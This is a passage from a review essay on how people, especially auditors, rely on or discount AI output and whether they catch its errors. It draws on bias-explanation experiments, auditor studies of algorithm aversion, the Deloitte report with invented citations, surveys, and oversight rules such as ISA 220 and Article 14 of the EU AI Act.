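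With only 48 examples, even this correlation is very uncertain. If we treat the examples as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.64. The interval for the method with a correlation of 0.123 runs from about −0.17 to 0.39. These intervals overlap, so the study can't reliably rank these methods. Six annotators are also too few to represent reviewers in general, since one or two unusually perceptive people could change the result.

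The study had no comparison group that rated bias without explanations, so a positive correlation doesn't show that the explanations helped. An annotator might also have produced that correlation just by giving higher ratings to comments that mentioned race in a heated way.

Annotators found one of the input × gradient methods the easiest to interpret, but it did little to help them judge bias. Attention was the hardest to interpret, yet it had the second-highest correlation. If this pattern holds in a larger study, how clear reviewers find an explanation would be a poor guide to whether it exposes bias.

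Developers also can't choose an explanation method by its general faithfulness. In automatic tests without human reviewers, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful a method was overall and how well it identified biased verdicts. A method can accurately estimate the influence of most words but still be wrong about the one that names a racial group.

### Seeing bias where there is little

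An experiment on news articles shows that false alarms also matter in judging bias. In *Plausibility Machines*, Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) had 504 US adults read an article and rate how biased it was. Some then read an explanation of the article's bias, written by either an expert or a language model, and rated the article again. The researchers did not tell them who had written the explanation. A control group read no explanation.

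On average, readers came closer to experts' ratings of the articles after reading an explanation. But for articles with little or no bias, the language model's explanations led people to see more bias than there was. Only the model's explanations significantly increased perceived bias. The expert explanations had a more cautious effect and were more accurate overall. Wessel and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the prompt, since a model asked to find bias will find it, however little there is.

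Readers who agreed with an article's politics also saw more bias in it after reading the model's explanation, but not after reading an expert's. Getting readers to see bias in an article they might be expected to defend would be a success for the AI only if the article was in fact slanted.

Overall accuracy can improve even as false alarms increase. Suppose a reader judges 100 articles, 50 slanted and 50 neutral, before and after reading an AI explanation of each.

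| | Slanted articles flagged (of 50) | Neutral articles flagged (of 50) | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 25 | 5 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 70% |
| After explanations | 40 | 15 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |

The reviewer catches 15 more slanted articles, and her accuracy rises by five points. But her ability to tell slanted articles from others has hardly changed, and mostly she has become more willing to call an article biased. If only 10 of the 100 articles were slanted, the same rates of correct flags and false alarms would give her 8 correct flags and 27 false alarms, and her accuracy would have fallen from 86% to 71%.

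We can't calculate d' for the real readers because Wessel and colleagues asked for ratings on a scale instead of yes-or-no answers, and the project page gives no effect sizes. The researchers also have not confirmed the excess of perceived bias in neutral articles with a statistical test. "Too much bias" means more than the experts saw, but experts can disagree about an article too.

The language model's explanations were themselves slanted, because they described articles as biased whether or not the articles contained much bias. Readers who accepted these explanations for neutral articles relied too much on the AI while believing that they had become more critical. A company that uses one AI system to look for bias in another's explanations could have the same problem, and a reviewer who trusts its warnings may reject sound decisions.

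### Decisions made after the AI is gone

A biased AI system might also affect people's decisions after they stop using it. A recruiter who has spent a year with a system that favours White candidates may learn to associate their résumés with success, and go on favouring them when she works alone. None of these experiments can show whether this happens. Wilson and colleagues always put the scenario without AI first, so they did not observe how people chose after working with a biased AI. Gaudeul and colleagues kept each professional in the same condition for all 12 choices, so they did not observe this either.

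To test for such carry-over, researchers would need people to choose alone, then with a biased AI, and then alone again. A second group should do the same with an unbiased AI, since people's choices may change with practice. If the share of people choosing mostly White candidates rose from 49% to 60% between the two rounds without AI in the first group, and from 49% to 51% in the second, the carry-over would be 9 points. If people noticed the bias, their later choices might shift in the opposite direction, and researchers would miss this if they looked only at decisions made with the AI.

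The nearest evidence comes from the résumé experiment, in which half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates and half took it afterwards. The test measures how strongly people associate racial groups with high or low status by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among people who took the test first.

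The evidence that taking the test first reduces bias is weaker than the announcement suggests. The order of the tasks affected how people chose between candidates for high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant. The 13% also measures a shift away from stereotypes across all the scenarios, including those without AI. Such a shift would offset the bias of an AI that follows stereotypes but add to the bias of one that goes against them. People's scores on the test did not predict their decisions, so if taking it helped, it may have done so just by reminding them to think about race.

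Reviewers need some feedback to turn a reminder into a lasting habit. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they rarely learn how their own decisions or the AI's turn out. A lender never sees whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, so she could repeat the system's bias for years without seeing a case that proves her wrong.

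## Studies of professional auditors

Auditors also get slow and unclear feedback, since even a loss far above the $1.2 million allowance could be bad luck. But they are trained to examine estimates, unlike most participants in the earlier experiments, and they have a professional duty to be sceptical. Researchers have mostly studied how much weight auditors give to evidence from an AI system, and much less often whether they notice its mistakes.

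### From the client's estimate to a proposed adjustment

A company's management makes the estimate, and the auditor decides whether it is reasonable. She can test management's method and data, look for evidence that conflicts with them, or get an independent estimate, often from valuation specialists in her own firm. If the evidence supports a different figure, she should propose an adjustment. Suppose management sets the allowance at $1.2 million and her firm's specialists think it should be $3 million. If she fully accepts the specialists' view, she proposes adding $1.8 million, which lowers profit before tax by the same amount. If she finds management's case partly convincing, she may propose less. Experimenters therefore use the size of the adjustment to measure how much weight auditors give to each side.

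Either the client or the audit firm may use AI. The client may supply an AI explanation of its $1.2 million figure, and an auditor who accepts the explanation leaves the figure unchanged. Or the firm's own AI system may arrive at $3 million, and an auditor who accepts that figure has to challenge the client. An auditor may therefore make too small an adjustment because she trusts the client's AI too much or her firm's AI too little. In the second case, being more sceptical of AI can make her less sceptical of the client.

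In the auditor experiments described here, any AI or automated tool is used on the auditor's side, so none tests an AI explanation supplied by a client. Most also use estimates with no known right answer. These experiments show which evidence influences auditors, but they can't measure how often auditors correctly flag flawed evidence or wrongly flag sound evidence.

### Discounting evidence from the firm's own AI

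Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice from a computer more heavily than the same advice from a person. Unlike underreliance, it can occur whether the advice is good or bad.

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, particularly when the client had used relatively objective inputs. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail and reports the adjustments.

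The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, averaging about four years' experience. They read about a bank's allowance for loan losses, which depended on the value of the property that borrowers had pledged. Higher property values reduced the expected losses and raised the bank's profit. The bank and the audit firm agreed that the old valuations were out of date, but the bank had raised them more than the audit firm had. The audit firm had used three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. The firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

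Half of the auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and half that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The reports were otherwise identical, and the case materials described both sources as approved by the firm. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version, the bank applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way. In the other, its loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgment and a variety of methods. The bank's figures were the same in both versions.

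| How the bank updated property values | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Market data, applied uniformly | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Staff judgment | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

When the bank had used market data, auditors proposed adjusting for an average of about 40% of the $28 million gap if the contrary evidence came from the AI system, compared with 71% if it came from people. This made the adjustments 43% smaller with the AI system. At the same percentages, an auditor would propose about $0.7 million instead of $1.3 million for the $1.8 million gap in the customer example. Some auditors may have proposed the full amount and others nothing. When the bank had relied on staff judgment, the difference between the two sources could be due to chance.

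Auditors rated the client bank's evidence more highly when the bank's method was structured, whichever source their own firm had used. The higher rating was associated with a significantly smaller adjustment only when the opposing evidence came from the AI system. The researchers suggest that a structured method makes the client's evidence more persuasive, and that this matters more when the opposing evidence comes from a machine.

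The structured method did not protect against bias, because the bank could change the value of every loan by choosing a different index. Leaving out the third index made the evidence one-sided, much like an explanation that cites the punctual customer and omits the November letter. But the auditors had less to find because they saw the two methods side by side.

Only 4% of these auditors had used AI on an audit, so they may have had good reason to be cautious about an unfamiliar system. They rated the specialists and Amadeus as similarly credible (5.92 and 5.61 out of 7), but they were asked whether their firm considered the source credible, so they could still have had doubts of their own.

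It is also uncertain how far the effect depends on the client's method. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who wrongly answered questions about the source of the evidence or the bank's method. Including them raises the p-value for the interaction between source and method from 0.02 to 0.16. Both values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so give p-values half as large as the usual two-tailed tests.

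### More detail and a system that learns

If auditors discount the AI partly because they can't see how it works, a fuller explanation might help. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this with 98 audit managers. The client, an insurer, had set aside $560 million for claims, while the audit firm estimated $588 million. They disagreed mainly about how much people would drive after the pandemic. The insurer expected people to travel 16% less than in the past, and the audit firm's specialist, either human or AI, expected 10% less.

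Some managers received a memo that outlined the specialist's method and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

| Memo | Average adjustment, human specialists | Average adjustment, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.20 million | $12.76 million |
| More specific | $15.74 million | $16.66 million |

Managers again gave less weight to the AI system when the memo was brief, but the source made no clear difference when the memo was more specific. Commerford and Holman explain this with the elaboration likelihood model. According to this theory of persuasion, people who can't examine an argument closely rely on simple cues, such as whether it comes from an expert, and pay more attention to the argument itself when they have more information to assess.

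The extra detail seems to have raised reliance on the AI and lowered reliance on human specialists, but neither change was clear on its own (one-tailed p = 0.10 and 0.13). The more specific memo was also longer. If length alone made text more convincing, as the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues might suggest, reliance on both sources should have risen, but average reliance on the specialists fell. Perhaps the managers found more to criticise when they could see the assumptions. The experiment can't show whether such criticism was justified, because it didn't compare a sound memo with a flawed one.

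In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) told some of 100 auditors that their firm's AI valuation system learned and improved over time, and others that it used fixed rules. The client, an oil and gas company, had recorded a $13.2 million loss because a drilling patent had fallen in value. The system's estimate implied a further loss of $10.5 million. The auditors also saw forecasts of natural gas prices that were either fairly steady or volatile and conflicting.

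When the forecasts were volatile, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million if the system could learn and $4.97 million if it couldn't. When the forecasts were steady, the averages were $5.74 million and $6.73 million, respectively. The interaction was significant (one-tailed p = 0.04), but the difference between the two systems was not significant for either type of forecast. The $1.62 million gap under volatile forecasts had a one-tailed p of 0.06.

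A second experiment used 145 online participants with business degrees instead of auditors. They estimated the patent's value themselves, then saw a system estimate that was always 20% lower, and could revise their own. Ulla and Commerford calculated the weight each person gave to the system's advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − system's estimate)

If someone first estimated $10 million, received advice of $8 million and settled on $9 million, the weight given to the advice would be 0.5. This measures the influence of advice more directly than an adjustment does, because it compares each person's judgment before and after the advice. Participants again gave more weight to the learning system when uncertainty was high.

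*Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), Gies Business' summary of the version published in *The Accounting Review*, notes that this trust may be surprising in a profession built on verification, since learning systems are harder to inspect. The auditors had no track record showing that the learning system was more accurate. Ulla concludes that the way a firm describes its AI affects how people rely on it. Auditors could therefore come to rely on a poor system because of a flattering description.

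In these three studies, the researchers wrote the case materials and attributed some of the evidence to an AI. This let them keep the content the same, but because nobody judged the output of a working AI system, the studies provide little evidence about how auditors respond to a language model's prose.

### Threats to professional identity

Auditors may also discount AI because it makes them feel less competent. Peecher, Pietsch, Stirnkorb and Yamoah tested this in two paper-based experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands, published in *Contemporary Accounting Research* (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). Before working on an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. The second experiment added a control group that wrote about their commute.

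The case included good advice that relied heavily on an AI system. Auditors who had written about a weakness discounted the advice more than those who had written about their strengths. Those strengths had nothing to do with AI, so writing about them gave the auditors no new reason to think the advice was sound. The researchers suspect that many auditors feel inadequate about AI even without such a prompt. They write in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that they had expected to find doubts about algorithms or opaque systems, but their results pointed to a threat to professional identity instead.

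Moone describes the effects as strong but gives no figures. The advice was also always good, which matters more for error detection. Auditors who feel more secure may judge advice more objectively, and so reject bad advice as readily as they accept good advice, or they may accept more advice whether it is good or bad, like Reviewer B. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with some bad advice to find out which.

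### Evidence of too much acceptance

Other research suggests that auditors can rely on their tools too much. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, predicted that auditors would use cues from automated tools instead of searching carefully for information, and would become less sceptical as a result. He reports findings consistent with this. This behaviour is a clear case of automation bias, but the paper concerns automated audit tools in general, so it doesn't show whether written AI explanations have the same effect.

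A tool's reputation can also affect an auditor's judgment of the client. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors judged whether a client had overvalued part of its business. The researchers planted errors and inconsistencies in the client's assumptions, all suggesting that the value was too high. They told each auditor that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that the auditor's analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

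When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who believed their tool was sophisticated gave more weight to evidence that supported the client's value, while auditors who believed the same tool was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's description made no difference. The researchers attribute these results to a halo effect from the tool. They also argue that auditors who believed they had the better tool expected the partner to evaluate them more favourably for reaching the conclusion the client wanted.

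This experiment planted errors in the client's case, so it did not test whether auditors accept a wrong AI answer. The tool's description seems to have made auditors more willing to follow the partner's preference. The 84 auditors were split across four versions, with only about 21 in each, and one of the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts.

These results may be easier to reconcile with algorithm aversion than they first appear. In the bank experiment, an auditor who discounted the AI's evidence could agree with a client that didn't want an adjustment. In the experiment on tool descriptions, the sophisticated tool had an effect only when the partner wanted a gentler audit. An auditor who accepts a tool's output without searching further also saves herself work. In each case, the judgment that worries researchers causes the auditor less trouble. This fits the theory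 that people weigh the effort and trouble of checking, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the bank experiment, auditors who received the same evidence from human specialists proposed larger adjustments, even though they faced the same reluctant client.

For *AI Use in Auditing*, a 2025 conference paper, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, four auditors or managers and two technology specialists. They asked about the risks of automation bias, complacency and deskilling (losing skills through lack of practice, or never acquiring them).

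Most interviewees thought that firms could manage these risks by limiting AI to narrow tasks, keeping its use optional and training staff. More than 10,000 people in 14 countries used one large firm's platform. For some parts of the audit, AI was meant to do the first round of testing and pass the results to an auditor for review. One partner described a dilemma in dividing up the work. If AI does only the routine jobs, auditors lose the practice that taught them how those jobs should be done, but if it takes on difficult judgments, they lose experience in making them.

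Several interviewees worried that junior auditors would lose interest in routine work and become complacent, but Seethamraju and Hecimovic did not observe a loss of competence. They acknowledge that this favourable picture may be optimistic. Partners have a reason to describe their firm's safeguards as adequate, and a junior auditor who has never learned to do a task by hand may not notice that she lacks the skill.

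### Untidy files and processing fluency

If easy reading makes statements seem true, untidy documents should make auditors more suspicious. *Client data files and auditor skepticism* tested this with lists of customers' unpaid invoices, similar to the ledger an auditor would use to check the $1.2 million allowance.

The researchers prepared four versions of the list. Two contained five minor errors, including typing mistakes, blank spaces and a total that didn't match the balance sheet. One version with errors and one without also had columns irrelevant to the task, such as customers' phone numbers. Participants read that the chance of a significant misstatement was initially 20% and that the firm had tested ten invoices the year before. After looking at the list, they re-estimated the chance and chose how many invoices to test this year, up to 30.

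In the first experiment, an eye tracker recorded how often the gaze of 37 auditing students paused on the page. The researchers took more of these pauses, called fixations, as a sign that the list was harder to process. Students made more fixations when the list contained errors, and the increase was larger when the list also had extra columns. More fixations were associated with a higher estimate of the chance of misstatement, which was in turn associated with testing more invoices.

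The second experiment used 97 accounting professionals with audit experience, who averaged 9.5 years in public accounting. They worked online without an eye tracker, so the experiment measured their suspicion but not how fluently they read. When the list contained errors, they estimated a higher chance of misstatement and chose to test more invoices. Adding irrelevant columns to a list with errors made them choose to test still more invoices, but didn't clearly change their estimate of the chance of misstatement.

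The effect of the errors is hard to attribute to fluency, because a total that doesn't match the balance sheet is a good reason to investigate. The eye-tracking data can't separate the two explanations, since someone who spots such an error will probably look harder at the rest of the page. The extra columns are a better test of fluency, because a customer's phone number is irrelevant to whether their balance is right. Their effect on the professionals was less certain. The usual test found no significant interaction between errors and extra columns, although a test of the specific pattern the researchers had predicted was significant.

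The researchers say the additional testing is sometimes excessive and takes time from other parts of the audit. The professionals reported spending an average of 32% of their time cleaning up untidy files. The experiment didn't compare misstated accounts with sound ones, so it shows that auditors became more suspicious but not whether they became better at finding misstatements.

The experiment also doesn't show that polished AI prose makes auditors less suspicious. It compared untidy lists with ordinary clean ones, and a clean list may already be as easy to read as an auditor needs. Invoice lists also contain no argument, unlike many explanations. Still, if an AI system produces only tidy files and smooth explanations, auditors may no longer have typing mistakes and blank spaces to alert them to careless work.

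### Two planned experiments

Two projects would come closer to testing how generative AI affects expert judgment. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose to study what happens after an auditor has used it. They expect automation to make auditors feel less in control, less competent and less connected to colleagues, and therefore less motivated in their next task.

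In Holmstrom and Peters's first experiment, 120 junior auditors would examine a bank's loan losses. Half would do the work themselves, while the others would watch a ChatGPT-based tool do most of it and then record the outcome. Both groups would spend the same total time, and the researchers would then measure their motivation.

The second experiment, with 120 more senior auditors, would begin in the same way. Before the next task, half of the auditors would rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, and the others would rank something irrelevant. All of them would then judge a different client's loan-loss allowance without AI. The researchers would plant some problems that auditors could find in a single piece of information, and others that required them to connect several pieces, such as returns on a type of property and developments in a particular area. The researchers would also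 record how long each auditor spent on each piece of information.

Unlike the experiments on biased recommendations, this design would detect effects that continue after the AI is removed. It would not show whether auditors catch the AI's mistakes, because Holmstrom and Peters chose a first task that the AI could do adequately without human help.

With 30 auditors in each of its four groups, the second experiment would also miss modest effects. By a rough calculation, among auditors who did the irrelevant ranking, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between those who had used AI and those who hadn't. It would have the same chance of showing that ranking the rewards of their work reduces the harm only if the effect of AI differed by about one standard deviation between the two kinds of ranking. The proposal contains no results.

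Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, plan to vary fluency itself, which the wording experiments did not do. Some experts would receive a more fluent version of an AI system's output and others a less fluent one, with the same analysis and the same planted logical error in both. If fewer experts found the error in the more fluent version, the writing would be the likely cause. The conference abstract describes expected contributions but gives no results, and it doesn't identify the experts as auditors.

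Even a clear result would leave two questions unanswered. If every expert sees an explanation with an error, the experiment can't measure false alarms, so clumsy prose may only have made experts more likely to object to any explanation. Experts can also find a logical error from the text alone, so the experiment wouldn't show whether they notice missing evidence.

### The missing test

One literature search found no completed experiment in which auditors judge fluent AI explanations that contain a planted bias, though it could have missed a recent or unpublished study. The existing experiments used either real auditors or real AI prose, but not both.

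To test this directly, researchers would give auditors a client's AI explanation and a file to check it against. They would vary the fluency of the prose but keep the facts, length and expressed confidence the same. Half of the explanations would fairly summarise the file, and half would leave out a document like the November letter. The researchers would ask each auditor for an adjustment and record whether she opened the document and whether she objected to the explanation. These measures would distinguish an auditor who never found the letter from one who read it and still accepted the client's figure.

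To test for embedded bias, the researchers would also need to show each auditor several explanations with the same slant, since a single omission could be an ordinary error. They could then check whether the auditor noticed the pattern as well as each omission.

Finding enough auditors would be difficult. Suppose 50% of auditors catch the omission in clumsy prose and 35% catch it in fluent prose. If each auditor judges one explanation, an experiment would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be as large as the entire sample in the bank experiment, and testing the fair explanations would require more people. Stirnkorb, one of the researchers who studied professional identity, told Moone, "It is difficult to get access to auditors." Having each auditor judge several explanations would reduce the number needed, but auditors who find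 one omission may start looking for others.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The score was sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient. An audit version could test whether the direction of an error matters by using allowances that were too low or too high and attributing the explanation to either the client's accountants or its AI system. If auditors let more errors stand under the AI label whether the allowance was too low or too high, they would be deferring to the AI. If they did so only when it was too low, they might instead be using the label as a reason to avoid an argument with the client.

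## Evidence from practice: published failures, surveys and professional rules

In 2025 Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, gave an Australian government department a report that cited nonexistent books and articles and attributed invented words to a judge. The department later released emails, letters and checklists about the errors, so outsiders can follow much of what happened.

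Deloitte was doing consulting work, not a financial audit. It was examining the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which a computer system automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. The case is therefore evidence about how organisations check AI-assisted writing, but it provides little evidence about how auditors judge a client's estimate.

### The errors in Deloitte's report

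A reader of Deloitte's report, Chris Rudge, found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story. Rudge researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. The first error he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed to be outside her field.

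The errors differed in what a reviewer would have had to do to find them.

| Error | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| A non-existent book by Crawford, cited in six footnotes | Looking up the title |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court's orders, which have no such paragraphs | Opening the orders |
| A case number, used in three places, that belongs to an unrelated migration case | Looking up the number |
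| A real article by Terry Carney, cited under a wrong title for a recommendation it may not support | Reading the article |

Most of these are simple factual errors, like a false loss rate that anyone can check against the ledger. The Carney article is harder to judge because finding the right title doesn't settle whether its argument conflicts with the recommendation. A journalist suggested in an enquiry that it does, while Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and misguided.

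An official had looked at some references before Deloitte finished the report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR, 2025) released a list of twelve comments that the official sent to Deloitte on 1 July. Nine concern broken web links and three concern page numbers. The books invented in Crawford's name had no links in the final report, so testing links couldn't have exposed them. The emails don't show what else the department checked.

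### How Deloitte corrected them

The department forwarded the first media enquiry to Deloitte on 22 August, and Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the department forwarded a second enquiry, about the false quotation. Deloitte eventually revised its summary of the court case as well as the footnotes.

Deloitte replaced the invented Crawford book in all six footnotes with the same real chapter, which Crawford had co-written. The original footnotes had cited particular pages, but the replacements cited none. Rudge said the revised report sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more new ones. He took this as a sign that the original claim had not come from any particular source, as Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* relays from The Guardian.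 If he is right, someone was looking for evidence to fit sentences already written, and a reviewer who confirms that every new source exists could still miss this.

The department also marked each reference "Accurate" or "Review required", but its checks were inconsistent. The report repeatedly cited a 2017 Commonwealth Ombudsman report as No. 3 instead of No. 2. The department's list flags this error in three footnotes but marks it "Accurate" in two others. The list also marks citations of another article by Carney "Accurate" even though they name two different journals.

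The lists record whether each source exists and whether its details are right. They have no column for whether the source supports the claim, which is the question Rudge raised.

The role of AI became known later. In a letter of 8 September, Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, wrote that Deloitte had told Australia's Department of Finance about its use of AI six days earlier. Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and said these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw's own department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment, AU$97,587 of the roughly AU$440,000 fee, and it did.

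Deloitte sent Rishniw a revised report on 26 September, after a review directed by its chief risk officer. The firm said the findings and recommendations had not changed. It added a description of the agreed AI tools for technical work, but its covering letter didn't mention the AI used for citations.

DEWR's web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes. On 3 February 2026, DEWR replaced the report again to make further corrections, without saying what they were. The chief risk officer's review may therefore have missed some errors, although the later changes could have had another cause.

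### What remains unknown about the review

In an October letter of apology, Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). She didn't say which processes, or who should have carried them out. The released documents also don't show who at Deloitte read the report before delivery, whether that person opened any of the sources, or how much time they had. Deloitte's letter about the later review lists the changes that followed but doesn't explain how the reviewers found the errors.

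These gaps matter because several different failures could have produced the same report. A reviewer may have read the footnotes and found them convincing, which would fit the research on fluency. She may have assumed the software had formatted real citations correctly, which would be automation bias. Or nobody may have reviewed the citations. The chief executive's wording fits the last possibility best but doesn't rule out the others. We therefore can't tell from this case whether fluent writing misled anyone at Deloitte.

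### Why published failures don't give a detection rate

The public learns of a failure only after three things have happened. Someone makes an error, the organisation's reviewers fail to stop it, and somebody else finds it and makes it public. The expected number of published failures is therefore

published failures = N × e × (1 − h) × r

where N is the number of AI-assisted documents, e is the share that contain a serious error, h is the share of those that reviewers catch before release, and r is the share of the remaining flawed documents that outsiders expose.

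The number of published failures doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors, because very different catch rates can produce the same number. Suppose newspapers report 12 failures. These could come from 10,000 documents of which 4% were flawed, if reviewers caught 70% of the flawed ones and outsiders exposed a tenth of those they missed. They could also come from 10,000 documents of which 1% were flawed, if reviewers caught only 40% and outsiders exposed a fifth of those they missed. Published failures also leave out false alarms, since a company doesn't usually announce that a reviewer rejected a sound report. Nobody can therefore calculate d' or c from published failures.

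The number of published cases could grow because people are using AI more or looking harder for its mistakes, even if reviewers aren't getting worse. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that after the Deloitte case, officials began asking other departments whether they had concerns about the firm's work. If they found more errors, part of the increase would be due to the search.

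The value of r also depends on the kind of error. Rudge could recognise an invented book because the report was public, he knew the field, and anyone can look up a title. Outsiders can't find a letter in a company's private file, and they rarely see enough of its AI explanations to notice a slant. Published cases are therefore likely to include too many invented references and too few omissions and embedded biases. They can establish that a particular error is possible. For example, a large firm can deliver a report with a false court quotation, and a government department can publish it, without anyone stopping the error.

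### What auditors say about checking AI

Surveys reach many more people than case studies, but they mostly record opinions. Caseware's *New Research Shows Two-Thirds of Audit and Accounting Professionals Actively Embrace AI* (2026) summarises a survey by the market research company IDC. Caseware, which sells audit software, sponsored the survey. The 1,005 respondents were senior staff, from directors to partners and chief executives. About 40% worked in the United States, and the rest in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands.

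In the survey, 64% said auditors should always validate AI outputs they rely on in professional judgments. A second release, Caseware's *AI Is Reshaping Audit and Accounting* (2026), reports that 79% considered algorithmic bias to be at least a moderately significant risk in critical uses such as fraud detection. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 88% saw some risk that AI would undermine professional judgment.

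The larger percentages are high partly because the researchers grouped several answers together. The 79% combines "moderately", "very" and "extremely" significant, and the 88% includes anyone who agreed to any degree. The survey also reached more people who manage audit work than people who do the detailed checking. Its sponsor sells AI tools to auditors and so has an interest in showing that auditors welcome AI and want safeguards, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

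Surveys run by professional bodies can have sampling problems too. ICAEW (the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales) and twelve other institutes surveyed 2,718 accountants through an open link, without quotas. According to the survey's notes, the results don't represent the profession as a whole.

Even with a better sample, the survey wouldn't measure detection, because its questions are about what auditors should do. An auditor can believe in validating every output but skip the check on a busy day, or do it and miss the errors. Suppose the 64% who favour constant validation all do it and everyone else accepts outputs unread. The whole group would catch about 38% of errors if validation catches 60% of them, but only about 13% if it catches 20%. The survey result would be the same in both cases. People can also distrust a system and follow it anyway, as the student pilots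 did in the flight simulator.

### What professional rules require

International auditing standards address automation bias. ISA 200, which sets out an auditor's overall objectives, requires auditors to "plan and perform an audit with professional skepticism". ISA 220 (Revised), on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias as an example of an unconscious bias that can weaken that scepticism. It describes the bias as a tendency to favour the output of automated systems even when human reasoning or contradictory information casts doubt on it.

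This description fits an auditor who has read the November letter and still prefers the AI's account of the customer. It fits less well if she never finds the letter, because she has no contradictory information to ignore. The discussion of automation bias is explanatory material, which helps auditors apply the standard but doesn't add requirements. It doesn't prescribe a test of whether auditors catch errors in AI outputs.

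More detailed requirements may not come soon. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes these standards, held eight roundtables on AI and other new technology, with more than 240 participants. Accounting Today reports that the board then decided to pursue non-authoritative guidance on applying the current standards.

National regulators have also largely left it to firms to measure whether reviewers detect errors. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025, including advice on documentation. In a review published alongside it, the council found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. In the United States, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported in 2024 that some firms expected work done with generative AI to get the same supervision and review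 as other work. Equal supervision is a sensible minimum, but it may not be enough if AI makes different mistakes from a junior auditor or presents them more convincingly.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That could help the recruiters and lenders who told Gaudeul and colleagues that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

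These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and judging individuals' creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Estimating losses on what business customers owe isn't one of the listed uses, so Article 14 wouldn't normally cover the explanation of the $1.2 million allowance.

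Article 14 doesn't prescribe a test of detection either. It sets no minimum hit rate, no limit on false alarms and no requirement to plant errors. A regulator or court might read "effectively" as requiring evidence that oversight works, but the article doesn't specify what evidence. Its strictest provision generally requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but doesn't require anyone to measure how often both are wrong.

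People can also know about automation bias without overcoming it, since learning about it didn't help Skitka's students notice what the aid didn't report. Carnat doubts that the human oversight in Article 14 deals adequately with automation bias, and compares that oversight with the "meaningful" human intervention that EU data protection law requires. She proposes building prompts that encourage people to think into AI systems and making everyone who develops or supplies the systems accountable, so that responsibility doesn't fall mainly on the final reviewer. Experiments can test whether such prompts help reviewers catch more errors.

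## Trials of changes to how one person reviews

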